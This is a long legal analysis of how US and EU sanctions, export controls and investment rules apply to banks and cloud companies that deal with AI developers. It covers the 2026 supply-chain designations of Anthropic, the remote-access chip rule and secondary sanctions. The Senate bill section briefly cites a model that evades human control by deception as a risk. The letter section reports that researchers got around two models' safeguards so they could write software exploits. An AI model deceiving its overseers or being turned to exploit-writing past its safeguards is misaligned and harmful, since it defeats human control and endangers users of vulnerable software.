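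Whether the rules cover an investment also depends on what counts as "develops". In 2025 the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company behind Manus, an AI agent built by a Chinese team. According to press reports, Benchmark's lawyers thought the rules did not apply, partly because Manus ran on other companies' models, and the Treasury asked questions about the deal. A rule based on activities avoids the delay of listing each company, but it leaves investors to judge whether a company is covered.

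The programme mostly does not cover foreign investors. But an American parent company must take all reasonable steps to stop the foreign companies it controls from making investments the parent would be prohibited from making. An American who works for a foreign fund may not knowingly direct such an investment.

In December 2025 Congress gave the programme a statutory basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence bill. The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries covered, and adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new regulations. Part 850 stays in force until they replace it.

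### An order against an American developer

All these rules target foreign companies, and each rests on a statute. In 2026 the United States government tried to cut off an American developer without a statute that allowed it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. About an hour later Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the title the government now uses for the secretary of defense), wrote on X that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, nobody who did business with the American military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary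 Judgment* (2026) reproduces the post.

Those words went well beyond the use of Claude in weapons. Amazon and Google, both defence contractors, are among Anthropic's largest investors. According to Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, wrote that they and Nvidia would have to sell their stakes. The post did not mention shares, and one could argue that holding them is not an activity. Buying more would be harder to defend. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted Microsoft among the investors that also supply the military, and warned of disastrous consequences for Anthropic. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) argues that the Pentagon had no power to stop contractors from investing, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called that part "flatly illegal".

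The formal designation that followed in early March was much narrower. It relied on section 3252 of Title 10, a procurement statute that lets the secretary keep a supplier out of the department's national-security computer systems. Meanwhile, investors were trying to limit the damage, and a trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote to object, as Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported.

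At a hearing in March, a government lawyer conceded that Hegseth's post had no legal effect, according to S&P Global. But the government would not agree to an injunction against it. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. Her order left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Lin 2026).

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government asked the court to ignore the plain words of the post, arguing that Hegseth obviously lacked the power to issue such an order. The court refused, because the department can choose its contractors and could have enforced the ban quietly by giving no further work to companies that ignored it. Several law firms had already told their clients that the order might be far-reaching and that contractors should perhaps reconsider their ties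 with Anthropic. The court called the ban a "secondary boycott" and held it unlawful, since the government had conceded that no statute supported it. It also held that the designation violated section 3252 and that the measures violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

Anthropic lost a parallel case over a second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority held that this statute does not require bad intent. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. But the two courts disagreed over whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

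The surviving designation restricts products. Contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it, and stop if the department tells them to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). How far these duties extend to a contractor's ordinary office work is unsettled. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the order as in force. Nothing in these accounts would require Amazon to sell its Anthropic shares or bar it from buying more.

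Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

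If Anthropic had been a Chinese company, the president could probably have achieved nearly everything in Hegseth's post lawfully, by declaring an emergency and freezing its assets. The emergency statute mostly doesn't reach a domestic company, because it covers only foreign threats and foreign interests in property. A domestic company also has constitutional rights that a foreign company without a presence in the United States may lack. The government's remaining leverage over Anthropic's investors was their wish to keep their military contracts, which may have made some of them hesitate until the court stepped in.

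### The bank in T

The limits on a bank in state T that lends to a listed developer in state S depend largely on which of these tools T copies into its own law. The table covers each rule separately, as if T had adopted no other.

| Rule in T's law | Two-year loan for salaries | Loan for controlled chips that lack an export licence | Buying new shares on an exchange | Processing payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
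| Asset freeze | No | No | No | No |
| Securities ban, like the American military-industrial list | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Export listing with a clause like General Prohibition Ten | Yes | No, if the bank knows | Yes | Yes, unless the bank knows of an unlawful export |
| Loan and capital-market ban, like the EU's | No | No | No | Yes |
| Investment rule like Part 850 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row assumes ordinary loans. If the bank required a seat on the developer's board as a condition of lending, Part 850 would treat the loan like a purchase of shares.

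If a bank lent to a developer before the listing, a freeze bars it from paying out any undrawn part of the loan. The bank also cannot simply collect repayments, because the money belongs to a listed person until the bank takes it. American rules would normally require repayments to go into a blocked account, while European rules allow authorities to release money for debts that predate the listing. Under a securities ban, the loan continues.

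Even if T adopts none of these rules, the United States still claims that General Prohibition Ten binds the bank if it knowingly pays for chips under American export controls that the developer has no licence to receive. It makes this claim even if the bank lends in its own currency and no dollars pass through New York.

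## Does renting computing power to a listed developer break the rules?

Whether a cloud company may rent computing power to a listed developer depends on which kind of restriction a government has used. Export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technology move, and a rented chip stays where it is. Under American export rules, a cloud company could therefore until recently rent chips to a listed developer over the internet without a licence, although a bank that paid for the developer's purchase of the same chips could break those rules. Asset freezes and some sectoral bans also apply to services.

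### Why renting did not count as exporting

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised a company that providing cloud computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider might need a licence to send the customer controlled software or unpublished manuals. It did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

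The bureau kept to this view in two later opinions. In 2011 it decided that a cloud company does not become an exporter just because it employs foreign technicians. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) noted that the bureau's opinions put the burden of compliance on the user, not the provider. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with foreign customers who send data to a program on an American server and get results back. The bureau found no export of software, even if the customer was a foreign government, but added that technology might be exported in the process.

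This left a large gap in the Entity List. A supplier needs a licence to send SenseTime an American chip, but a company could rent it time on the same chip without one, because nothing was sent. Tan (2026) wrote in May, in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, that Chinese firms could legally rent advanced chips even in data centres inside the United States. He suggested that the government might have had reasons to leave the gap open. Rentals earn money for American companies and may let intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing, and the government could threaten to cut them off later.

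### Weapons, military intelligence and customer checks

The 2009 opinion contained an exception. American citizens and companies need a licence for any service, including cloud computing, that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. But the company that requested the opinion had told the bureau that it could not see what its customers ran, so it would seldom have known enough to need a licence.

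In May 2025 the bureau issued a policy statement on training AI models for customers from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Under the statement, a supplier may need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud company if it knows the company will use them to train a model for such a customer, for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A company that already has the chips may need a licence before it starts such training, and so may Americans who support it. The statement did not restrict renting out computing power for an ordinary chatbot, even to a developer on the Entity List.

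Cloud companies also had little duty to find out who their customers were. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The proposal was based on presidential orders from 2021 and 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the department never finished the rule.

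### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of the bureau's rules, to cover remote access as well as exports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred it to its banking committee but had not passed it by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

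The House text covers access by a foreign person through a network connection, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. A separate Senate bill, S. 3519, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), is narrower. It would apply only if the customer is a government, company or person connected with one of a few countries, such as China and Russia, and the secretary of commerce finds that the use poses a serious risk. Examples of such uses include training a model that makes it much easier to build biological weapons, or one that evades human control by deception. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access for ten years.

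The Senate bill covers access only if it comes from outside the United States and from somewhere "other than where the item is physically located". A Chinese developer could open an office in Malaysia and log on from there to a Malaysian data centre. If "where" means the country, the bill might not cover that rental.

Both texts would give the bureau the power to require licences for rentals, but neither would itself forbid any. Cloud companies would need licences only once the bureau used that power. The power would extend to data centres inside the United States, which ordinary export controls do not cover because the chips there have never left the country.

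The Cloud Security Act has a more modest purpose. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced it on 26 June 2026. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) reports that the bill's text would require know-your-customer rules to establish whether certain foreign entities are using American data centres to train models. But *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, describes cloud companies voluntarily reporting suspected misuse. Both could be right if the bill makes identity checks compulsory and reporting voluntary. Four days after its introduction, the bill had no number, and it faces the same deadline in January.

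### The letter about Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted as though it already had power over remote access. On 12 June it sent the American developer Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something the regulations do not otherwise restrict. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreigner access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter followed reports that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

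Mayer Brown raises several objections to the letter. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, or access to one as an export. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item, but the letter did not identify one. The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied to every foreigner. The three advisory opinions supported the opposite view, and the Remote Access Security Act would hardly be necessary if the department already had the power.

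The department could answer that a model able to write working attacks is unlike the business software in the earlier opinions. That argument supports some control over the models, but not a licence requirement for a Canadian accountant.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Such cases are hard to win because the 2018 Act exempts the department's decisions from the general statute on judicial review. A challenger usually has to argue that the department went beyond its powers altogether or violated the Constitution.

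The department granted the first relief on 26 June, when it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Its letter did not mention an exemption for Fable 5. The dispute about authority continued after the June letters, because the department made a similar claim over rented chips five months later.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the sender knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies, listed or not, that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo.

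The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that the bureau adds up over all the chips that covered customers can use. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts it to 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 334 of its newer B200s. Tan cites a press report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. If they were B200s, that would be nearly seven times the threshold.

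The rule also binds cloud companies that already have their chips. Under the export regulations, a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country counts as a transfer, even if the item never moves. According to the bureau, a data centre in Malaysia therefore needs a licence if it starts renting enough chips to a Chinese developer, even if it had no part in importing them. Centres that were already providing significant computing to such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

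The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau did not say which prohibition these existing data centres would be breaking. That matters to a cloud company trying to find out whether it could be fined for the rental itself or would only lose access to future chips.

A company that sells chips to a foreign data centre must now obtain details of how the centre screens its clients and their owners. If the centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. The regulations cannot make a small data centre screen its clients, but they give Nvidia and its distributors a strong reason not to supply one that doesn't.

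The bureau made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. ByteDance could rent a large cluster abroad to choose which videos to show people, if it used the cluster only for that and the exporter reported the arrangement. It could not use the exception to train a model that generates videos.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese developer could rent 5,000 chips in Virginia without triggering it. Tan had argued that Congress should deal with domestic and foreign data centres together, because controls on foreign ones alone would encourage Chinese firms to rent in America. Those firms may hesitate, since American agencies can collect intelligence more easily there.

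### Does the bureau have the power?

WilmerHale doubts that the Bureau of Industry and Security has clear statutory authority for every part of the rule. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes that wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

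The case for the rule is strongest for new shipments. The bureau has long required licences based on what a buyer will do with an item, and Tan thought it could already attach conditions about cloud customers to chip exports. The case is weaker for chips that a foreign company bought lawfully years ago and now rents to someone new. The bureau then depends on treating a new customer as a new end use, and a court might see this as regulating the rental service itself.

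The bureau's claim that its October 2023 rule already covered some rentals is more surprising. That rule restricted chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. The bureau now reads those words as covering a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power remotely, and it has told companies that broke that requirement to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calls the position retroactive, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the bureau's assertions about earlier rentals as contestable. The old rule did not mention rented computing. Tan described such rentals as legal in May 2026, and many companies believed the same, so a company facing a fine could argue that it had no fair warning.

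If the bureau is right, banks may also be at risk, because General Prohibition Ten covers past violations. A lender that refinanced a Malaysian data centre, knowing that a Chinese developer had long been the centre's main customer, might now be breaking the rule, although it saw nothing unlawful when it made the original loan.

### Sanctions that cover services

An American asset freeze covers services as well as money, so it can apply to a rental even if the rental is not an export. The 2009 opinion also warned that the Treasury's rules might require a licence for services outside the export rules. An American cloud company may not rent computing power to Sberbank for training GigaChat, no matter where the servers are or how few chips the bank wants.

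The Treasury has enforced such rules against software companies. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay the Treasury about $3 million, partly for providing software and related services to listed persons and to users in Cuba, Iran, Syria and Russian-occupied Crimea. Some of the services came from servers in Ireland, but Microsoft was still liable because it is an American company.

Some American bans cover a whole country. Americans generally may not provide services to Iran, so renting a cluster to an Iranian start-up is forbidden even if the start-up is not on any sanctions list. The Treasury makes an exception for cloud services that support communication over the internet, but a contract to train a large model would probably not qualify.

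The American measure on cloud services to Russia is much narrower than its name suggests. A Treasury determination of June 2024, in force since that September, bars Americans from providing anyone in Russia with IT consultancy or design services. It also bars support and cloud services for business management software and for design and manufacturing software. This stops a Russian factory from using an American design program online. It does not obviously stop an unlisted Russian developer from renting chips alone, unless the cloud company also helps to design the system.

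The European Union closed that gap for companies bound by its own law. In its 19th package of sanctions against Russia, adopted on 23 October 2025, it added computing to the services that Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014 prohibits. Nobody bound by the regulation may provide these services, directly or indirectly, to the Russian government or to any company or body established in Russia:

- AI services, meaning access to models or to platforms for training, adjusting or running them;
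- high-performance computing, including computing on graphics processors;
- quantum computing.

The EU ban has no equivalent of the American 758-chip threshold, and the authorities do not have to show that the customer works for the army. It covers access to a finished model as well as the chips for training one. But because it applies to entities established in Russia, it would not cover a Russian developer's subsidiary in Kazakhstan unless the subsidiary passed the service back to its parent. The American rule covers that subsidiary because it depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

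The European ban sets no numerical threshold for high-performance computing, so it is arguable whether the ban covers a small company's ordinary web server. The EU has not imposed a similar services ban on Chinese developers.

### When governments list the hosting company

Governments can also sanction the compute provider itself. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian company that rented servers to people using the LockBit ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The next day, Dutch police said they had taken 127 of its servers offline in Amsterdam. They used their criminal powers over servers on Dutch territory, which an American listing could not have given them.

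In July 2025 the US Treasury listed Aeza Group, a hosting company in St Petersburg, for renting servers to ransomware groups and to sellers of data-stealing software. It also listed a British company that Aeza used to lease internet addresses. In November it added Hypercore, another British company, because Aeza had moved its network there to escape the first listing.

No American law had required Zservers or Aeza to refuse criminal customers in Russia, but the Treasury cut both companies off from American banks, suppliers and clients for serving them. It could use similar powers against a data-centre company that served a listed AI developer, if the order behind the developer's listing also covered those who give it material support. The hosting cases are only a rough precedent, because both companies had sought out criminal business, which is very different from having one listed customer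 among thousands.

### Is computing time an economic resource?

European asset freezes stop a rental only if computing time counts as an "economic resource", because they do not ban services outright. The EU's definition, like the Security Council's for North Korea, covers assets that can be used to obtain funds, goods or services. A cloud company's lawyer would argue that computing time is a service that ends when the rental does, and that the customer never acquires an asset.

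In *Möllendorf* (2007), sellers had agreed to transfer a property in Berlin to a buyer whom the EU then put on its al-Qaida sanctions list. The EU's highest court held that the asset freeze prevented the transfer even though the buyer had paid a fair price. A cloud company therefore could not defend renting to a listed developer by showing that the developer had paid the market rate.

*M and Others* (2010) concerned the British Treasury's restrictions on welfare payments to the wives of listed men, imposed because the men would share the food the money bought. The Court held that the freeze did not cover the payments, since a man could hardly turn his share of the family's meals into support for terrorism. It considered whether the benefit could be turned into something useful for the activity the freeze was meant to prevent.

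A commercial developer can sell access to the model it trains on rented computers, so a European court would probably treat a large rental to a listed developer as making an economic resource available. Storage for the staff's personal photographs is a harder case. The ban on services to Russia has made this question less important there. The EU froze Sberbank's assets in July 2022, but it has been clear only since October 2025 that renting the bank graphics processors is forbidden whether or not computing is an economic resource.

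### What a freeze cannot block

An American freeze applies only to property, so it may not cover software that nobody owns. In 2022 the Treasury listed Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, after North Korean hackers had used it. Much of it ran on programs that its developers had put on a blockchain and made impossible to change or withdraw. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that these programs were not property, because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. The court also refused to treat them as a service. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its list in March 2025.

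When an AI developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer. A freeze can stop Americans from paying a listed developer for access to models on its servers, but it is much less clear that it could stop them from using copies they already have.

The analogy with Tornado Cash is incomplete. A developer may claim copyright in its weights and attach conditions to their use, which gives it a stronger claim to ownership than anyone had in those programs. The judgment also binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Users could also rely on the emergency statute, which does not let the president restrict the exchange of "information or informational materials", but it is uncertain whether a file of model weights qualifies.

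For a cloud company, it matters who the customer is. Zhipu is on the Entity List, but an American company may download the weights Zhipu publishes and run them on rented chips. The cloud company then serves the American customer and supplies nothing to Zhipu.

Weights that travel in the other direction also face few restrictions. In 2025 the bureau's AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, created a control on the weights of some advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). The November 2026 rule removed that control (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). A developer in S that lawfully trains a model in a foreign data centre therefore doesn't need a special American licence to copy the weights home.

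### The tools compared

The table shows each tool separately, on the assumption that it binds the bank or cloud company. "Lend" means to make an ordinary loan for general purposes.

| Tool | May a bank lend to the developer? | May a cloud company rent it advanced chips? |
|---|---|---|
| American asset freeze | No | No |
| European asset freeze | No | Probably not, if the developer can sell what it builds |
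| Entity List | Yes | Yes, if no controlled item goes to the developer and the work is not for a prohibited weapons or intelligence use |
| American remote-access rule of November 2026 | Yes | Yes, up to the threshold; above it, only with a licence if the data centre is abroad |
| American securities ban | Yes | Yes |
| EU loan and capital-market ban | No | Yes |
| American investment rules (Part 850) | Yes | Yes |
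| American determination on Russian IT services | Yes | Yes, but not cloud versions of the covered business and design software |
| EU ban on AI and computing services to Russia | Yes | No |

A government that wants to use one measure to stop companies from both lending to a developer and renting it computing power has to use an asset freeze. Otherwise it needs separate rules for banks and cloud companies, and a developer cut off from one may still be able to use the other.

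### The cloud company from T

Suppose S is China, and the cloud company from T has a data centre in U with 1,600 H100 chips. The developer rents 1,000 of them. Neither T nor U has a rule of its own. The 1,000 chips amount to about 15.8 million units of processing performance, so the United States claims that the cloud company needs a licence.

If the company cuts the rental to 750 chips, the total falls to about 11.9 million, just under the threshold. The developer then uses 47 per cent of the data centre, which is also below the one-half mark in the bureau's reading of the 2023 rule. In a data centre with 1,400 chips, the same rental would be more than half, and the bureau might still object. The company would also cross the main threshold again if another Chinese customer rented 50 chips, because the bureau adds the two rentals together. The bureau also combines linked data centres, so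 the company could not avoid the rule by splitting the work between two connected sites.

If S is not under an American arms embargo and the developer's ultimate parent is not in a covered country, the remote-access rule does not apply, even if the developer is on the Entity List. The company could then rent out all 1,600 chips unless it knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

An asset freeze in T would have a greater effect than any of these thresholds. The company would have to end the service even if U allowed it, hold any money the developer had paid in advance, and probably refuse to hand over a half-trained model on its servers, since the model is the developer's property. If only U imposed the freeze, it would bind the company only for its business in U. The company might then move the next training run to a data centre in another country, but it could not move the model or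 the prepaid money that U had frozen.

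## Can one state's sanctions bind another state's banks and cloud companies?

The United States has no ordinary jurisdiction over a bank in T that lends in T's currency, or over a data centre that a company from T runs in U, but it reaches them in three ways. It prosecutes foreign banks whose dollar payments pass through American banks, it threatens to shut foreign banks out of its financial system even over business with no American link, and it claims lasting control over chips made with American technology, wherever they are.

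### Dollar payments

In June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, agreed to plead guilty to breaking American sanctions and pay about $8.97 billion. Between 2004 and 2012 it had moved more than $8.8 billion through American banks for customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Much of the Sudanese business came from its Geneva office, and most of it was lawful in Europe.

When a Sudanese company pays a Dutch supplier in dollars, the money usually moves between New York accounts that the two companies' banks hold directly or through other banks. American rules barred the New York banks from serving Sudan, but the banks often did so unknowingly because BNP Paribas staff left Sudanese names out of payment messages and routed some of the money through small regional banks. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act punishes people who wilfully cause a violation as well as those who commit one.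 On this theory, the French bank had caused American banks to break American law.

New York's banking regulator also barred parts of BNP Paribas from clearing dollars (settling payments through New York) for a year. The bank pleaded guilty, so the court in its case never ruled on whether a payment that passes briefly through New York is enough of a link to the United States.

A bank in T that lent dollars to Sberbank, whose assets the United States has frozen, would run the same risk. If the bank in T lent euros and no American bank or person took part, prosecutors could not use this theory.

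### Prosecuting a state-owned bank

If T's government owns the bank in T, the bank might claim immunity from foreign courts. Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned lender, tried this after American prosecutors charged it in 2019 with fraud, money laundering and conspiracy. According to The Straits Times' *Turkey's Halkbank, U.S. Justice Department agree to resolve criminal charges, judge says*, prosecutors accused the bank of secretly moving $20 billion of restricted funds for Iran, partly by turning oil revenue into gold and by documenting fake food shipments. Halkbank pleaded not guilty.

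A trial judge rejected the immunity claim in 2020. An appeals court agreed the next year, because the alleged conduct was commercial and so not protected by the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not cover criminal cases, and told the appeals court to look more closely at the judge-made law of immunity. In October 2024 the appeals court found no immunity there either, and a year later the Supreme Court let that decision stand. A state development bank that lends to an AI developer at interest would probably be denied immunity too. A ministry that gave the developer a grant would have a much better claim.

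The case ended without a trial. In March 2026 the Justice Department agreed to drop the charges if Halkbank avoided transactions that benefit Iran and let an outside firm review its compliance. Halkbank paid nothing and admitted no crime. A judge dismissed the indictment on 17 June, according to Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey’s Halkbank* (2026). The federal prosecutor in Manhattan cited Turkey's help in freeing Israeli hostages in Gaza and securing the 2025 ceasefire there, in a letter to the court quoted in TRT World's *Türkiye's Halkbank and US agree on settlement, potentially ending years of litigation*. The Treasury closed its own review without action. So a foreign bank's liability can depend on its government's relations with Washington, even after courts have ruled against the bank on the law.

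A Halkbank executive, Mehmet Hakan Atilla, had already gone to prison. When he appealed, the court held in 2020 that the emergency statute does not make it a crime to help a bank evade secondary sanctions that the Treasury has not yet imposed. It upheld his conviction because the evidence also proved a conspiracy to make American banks serve Iran. A foreign bank that defies a threat of secondary sanctions without using an American bank therefore risks losing access to the American financial system, but not prosecution on this ground.

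### Threats against foreign banks

Executive Order 14114, which President Biden signed on 22 December 2023, made such a threat to banks that serve Russia's war industry. It applies to foreign financial institutions that conduct significant transactions for anyone the United States has listed for working in certain parts of the Russian economy, including technology and defence. It also covers those that provide any service involving Russia's "military-industrial base", or that help to supply Russia with specified goods, such as certain machine tools and materials for making semiconductors, even if the buyer is not on any list.

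The Treasury can respond by forbidding American banks to open or keep a correspondent account for the foreign bank, or by freezing all the foreign bank's assets under American jurisdiction. The foreign bank makes its dollar payments through the correspondent account. The order does not require proof that the bank knew what it was financing, but the Treasury considers what managers knew, along with the transactions' size, number and connection to the war industry, and any attempt to hide them.

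In June 2024 the US Treasury widened its definition of Russia's military-industrial base to include everyone whose assets it had frozen under its main Russia sanctions order. The wider definition covers Sberbank, which develops GigaChat, so a bank in a third country that handled a large euro payment for training GigaChat could lose its dollar account even if it had broken no law in its own country. This risk does not extend to small everyday payments, and the Treasury said it would generally not penalize banks for trade in food and medicine.

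The order covers financial institutions, so a cloud company that rented chips to Sberbank would not lose a correspondent account, though the Treasury might still add the company to its sanctions list.

In October 2026 the State Department used a similar power against an alleged financier of an AI start-up. It sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which makes software for training AI models, along with the Beijing investor MiraclePlus and three linked entities. Zhisuan's founder, Linwei Ding, is a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing the company's trade secrets. The State Department said MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said it had received no warning, according to The Straits Times'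 *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

The official entry for one MiraclePlus fund, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), freezes the fund's property and restricts loans to it from American banks. It does not stop the fund from investing renminbi in another Chinese start-up. The sanctions rest on a law against the theft of American trade secrets, so the United States had a closer connection to the alleged wrong than it has to most foreign loans. The sanctions would be harder to defend if Zhisuan had merely built a powerful model.

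### Do secondary sanctions break international law?

Governments whose banks face these threats often call them illegal. The argument has four premises:

1. A state may make rules for conduct only if it has a recognised link to that conduct, such as its territory, its nationals or effects at home.
2. A euro loan from a bank in T to a developer in S has no such link to the United States.
3. Threatening the bank with the loss of its dollar account unless it refuses the loan amounts to making a rule for the bank.
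4. No exception in international law excuses this.

If all four hold, the United States has exceeded its jurisdiction.

The *Lotus* case (1927), about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, is a famous authority against the first premise. The League of Nations' court said that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad unless a rule forbids it. But the premise is probably sound, because most governments now argue as if a state needs a link to the conduct it regulates, and the United Nations secretariat's survey of practice lists the accepted links.

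Washington can answer the second premise by arguing that a loan to Russia's arms industry threatens American security, and many states punish some acts committed abroad against their security, such as counterfeiting their currency. This argument is plausible for a loan that pays for missiles aimed at an ally, but much weaker for a loan to a company that sells a chatbot, because nearly any business that makes a rival richer would then count as a threat.

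The main dispute is over the third premise. The United States replies that a state may close its own market to whomever it likes. The order restricts which accounts American banks may keep, and the United States plainly has the power to regulate American banks. The bank in T remains free to make the loan. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice said that a state need not continue trade relations longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it. The Court also declined to treat the American embargo as unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs.

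Critics answer that a right to refuse business does not include a right to attach whatever conditions a state likes. A country may turn tourists away, but it would look strange if it admitted only those who promised to obey its speed limits in their own countries. Moreover, *Nicaragua* was about an embargo on the target itself, whereas secondary sanctions put pressure on T, which has decided to let its banks lend to S and has done nothing to the United States.

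The reply still seems stronger when the penalty is only the loss of an account, because no general rule entitles a foreign bank to one. It is weaker when the Treasury freezes property the bank already holds in New York, and it fails if the United States has promised access by treaty and no exception applies. In 1996 the EU filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization over American penalties on foreign companies that did business in Cuba, but it suspended the complaint the next year after a political settlement, so the panel never ruled.

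The fourth premise is easier to defend. International law lets a wronged state take countermeasures, meaning acts that would otherwise breach its obligations, but only against the state responsible. If S attacked the United States, the attack would not entitle it to break its promises to T.

The EU has weakened its own case by using a similar method. In October 2025, its 19th package of sanctions against Russia banned dealings with eight banks and oil traders in Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong that the EU accused of circumventing its sanctions, according to *19th package of sanctions against Russia*, a summary from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The package also banned dealings with four banks in Belarus and Kazakhstan because of their connections to Russian payment and messaging systems. These bans formally bind only people and companies under EU jurisdiction,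 so the EU can deny that it regulates Kyrgyz banks. The United States can make the same argument about its bans on correspondent accounts.

### Rules that follow the chip

American export controls continue to apply after a sale. If a Malaysian company buys Nvidia chips and later sells them to a buyer in China, American law treats the second sale as a re-export that needs its own licence. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the version of the rule that covers advanced chips, a chip from a Taiwanese factory remains subject to American export controls after a foreign company builds it into a server.

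European governments objected to this method in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Some of the companies were American subsidiaries, and others made turbines under American licences. The European Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so their American origin gave Washington no power over the people who held them. Britain ordered several companies to ignore the American rules, and a Dutch court ordered an American-owned company in the Netherlands to deliver its goods. Washington lifted the restrictions that November.

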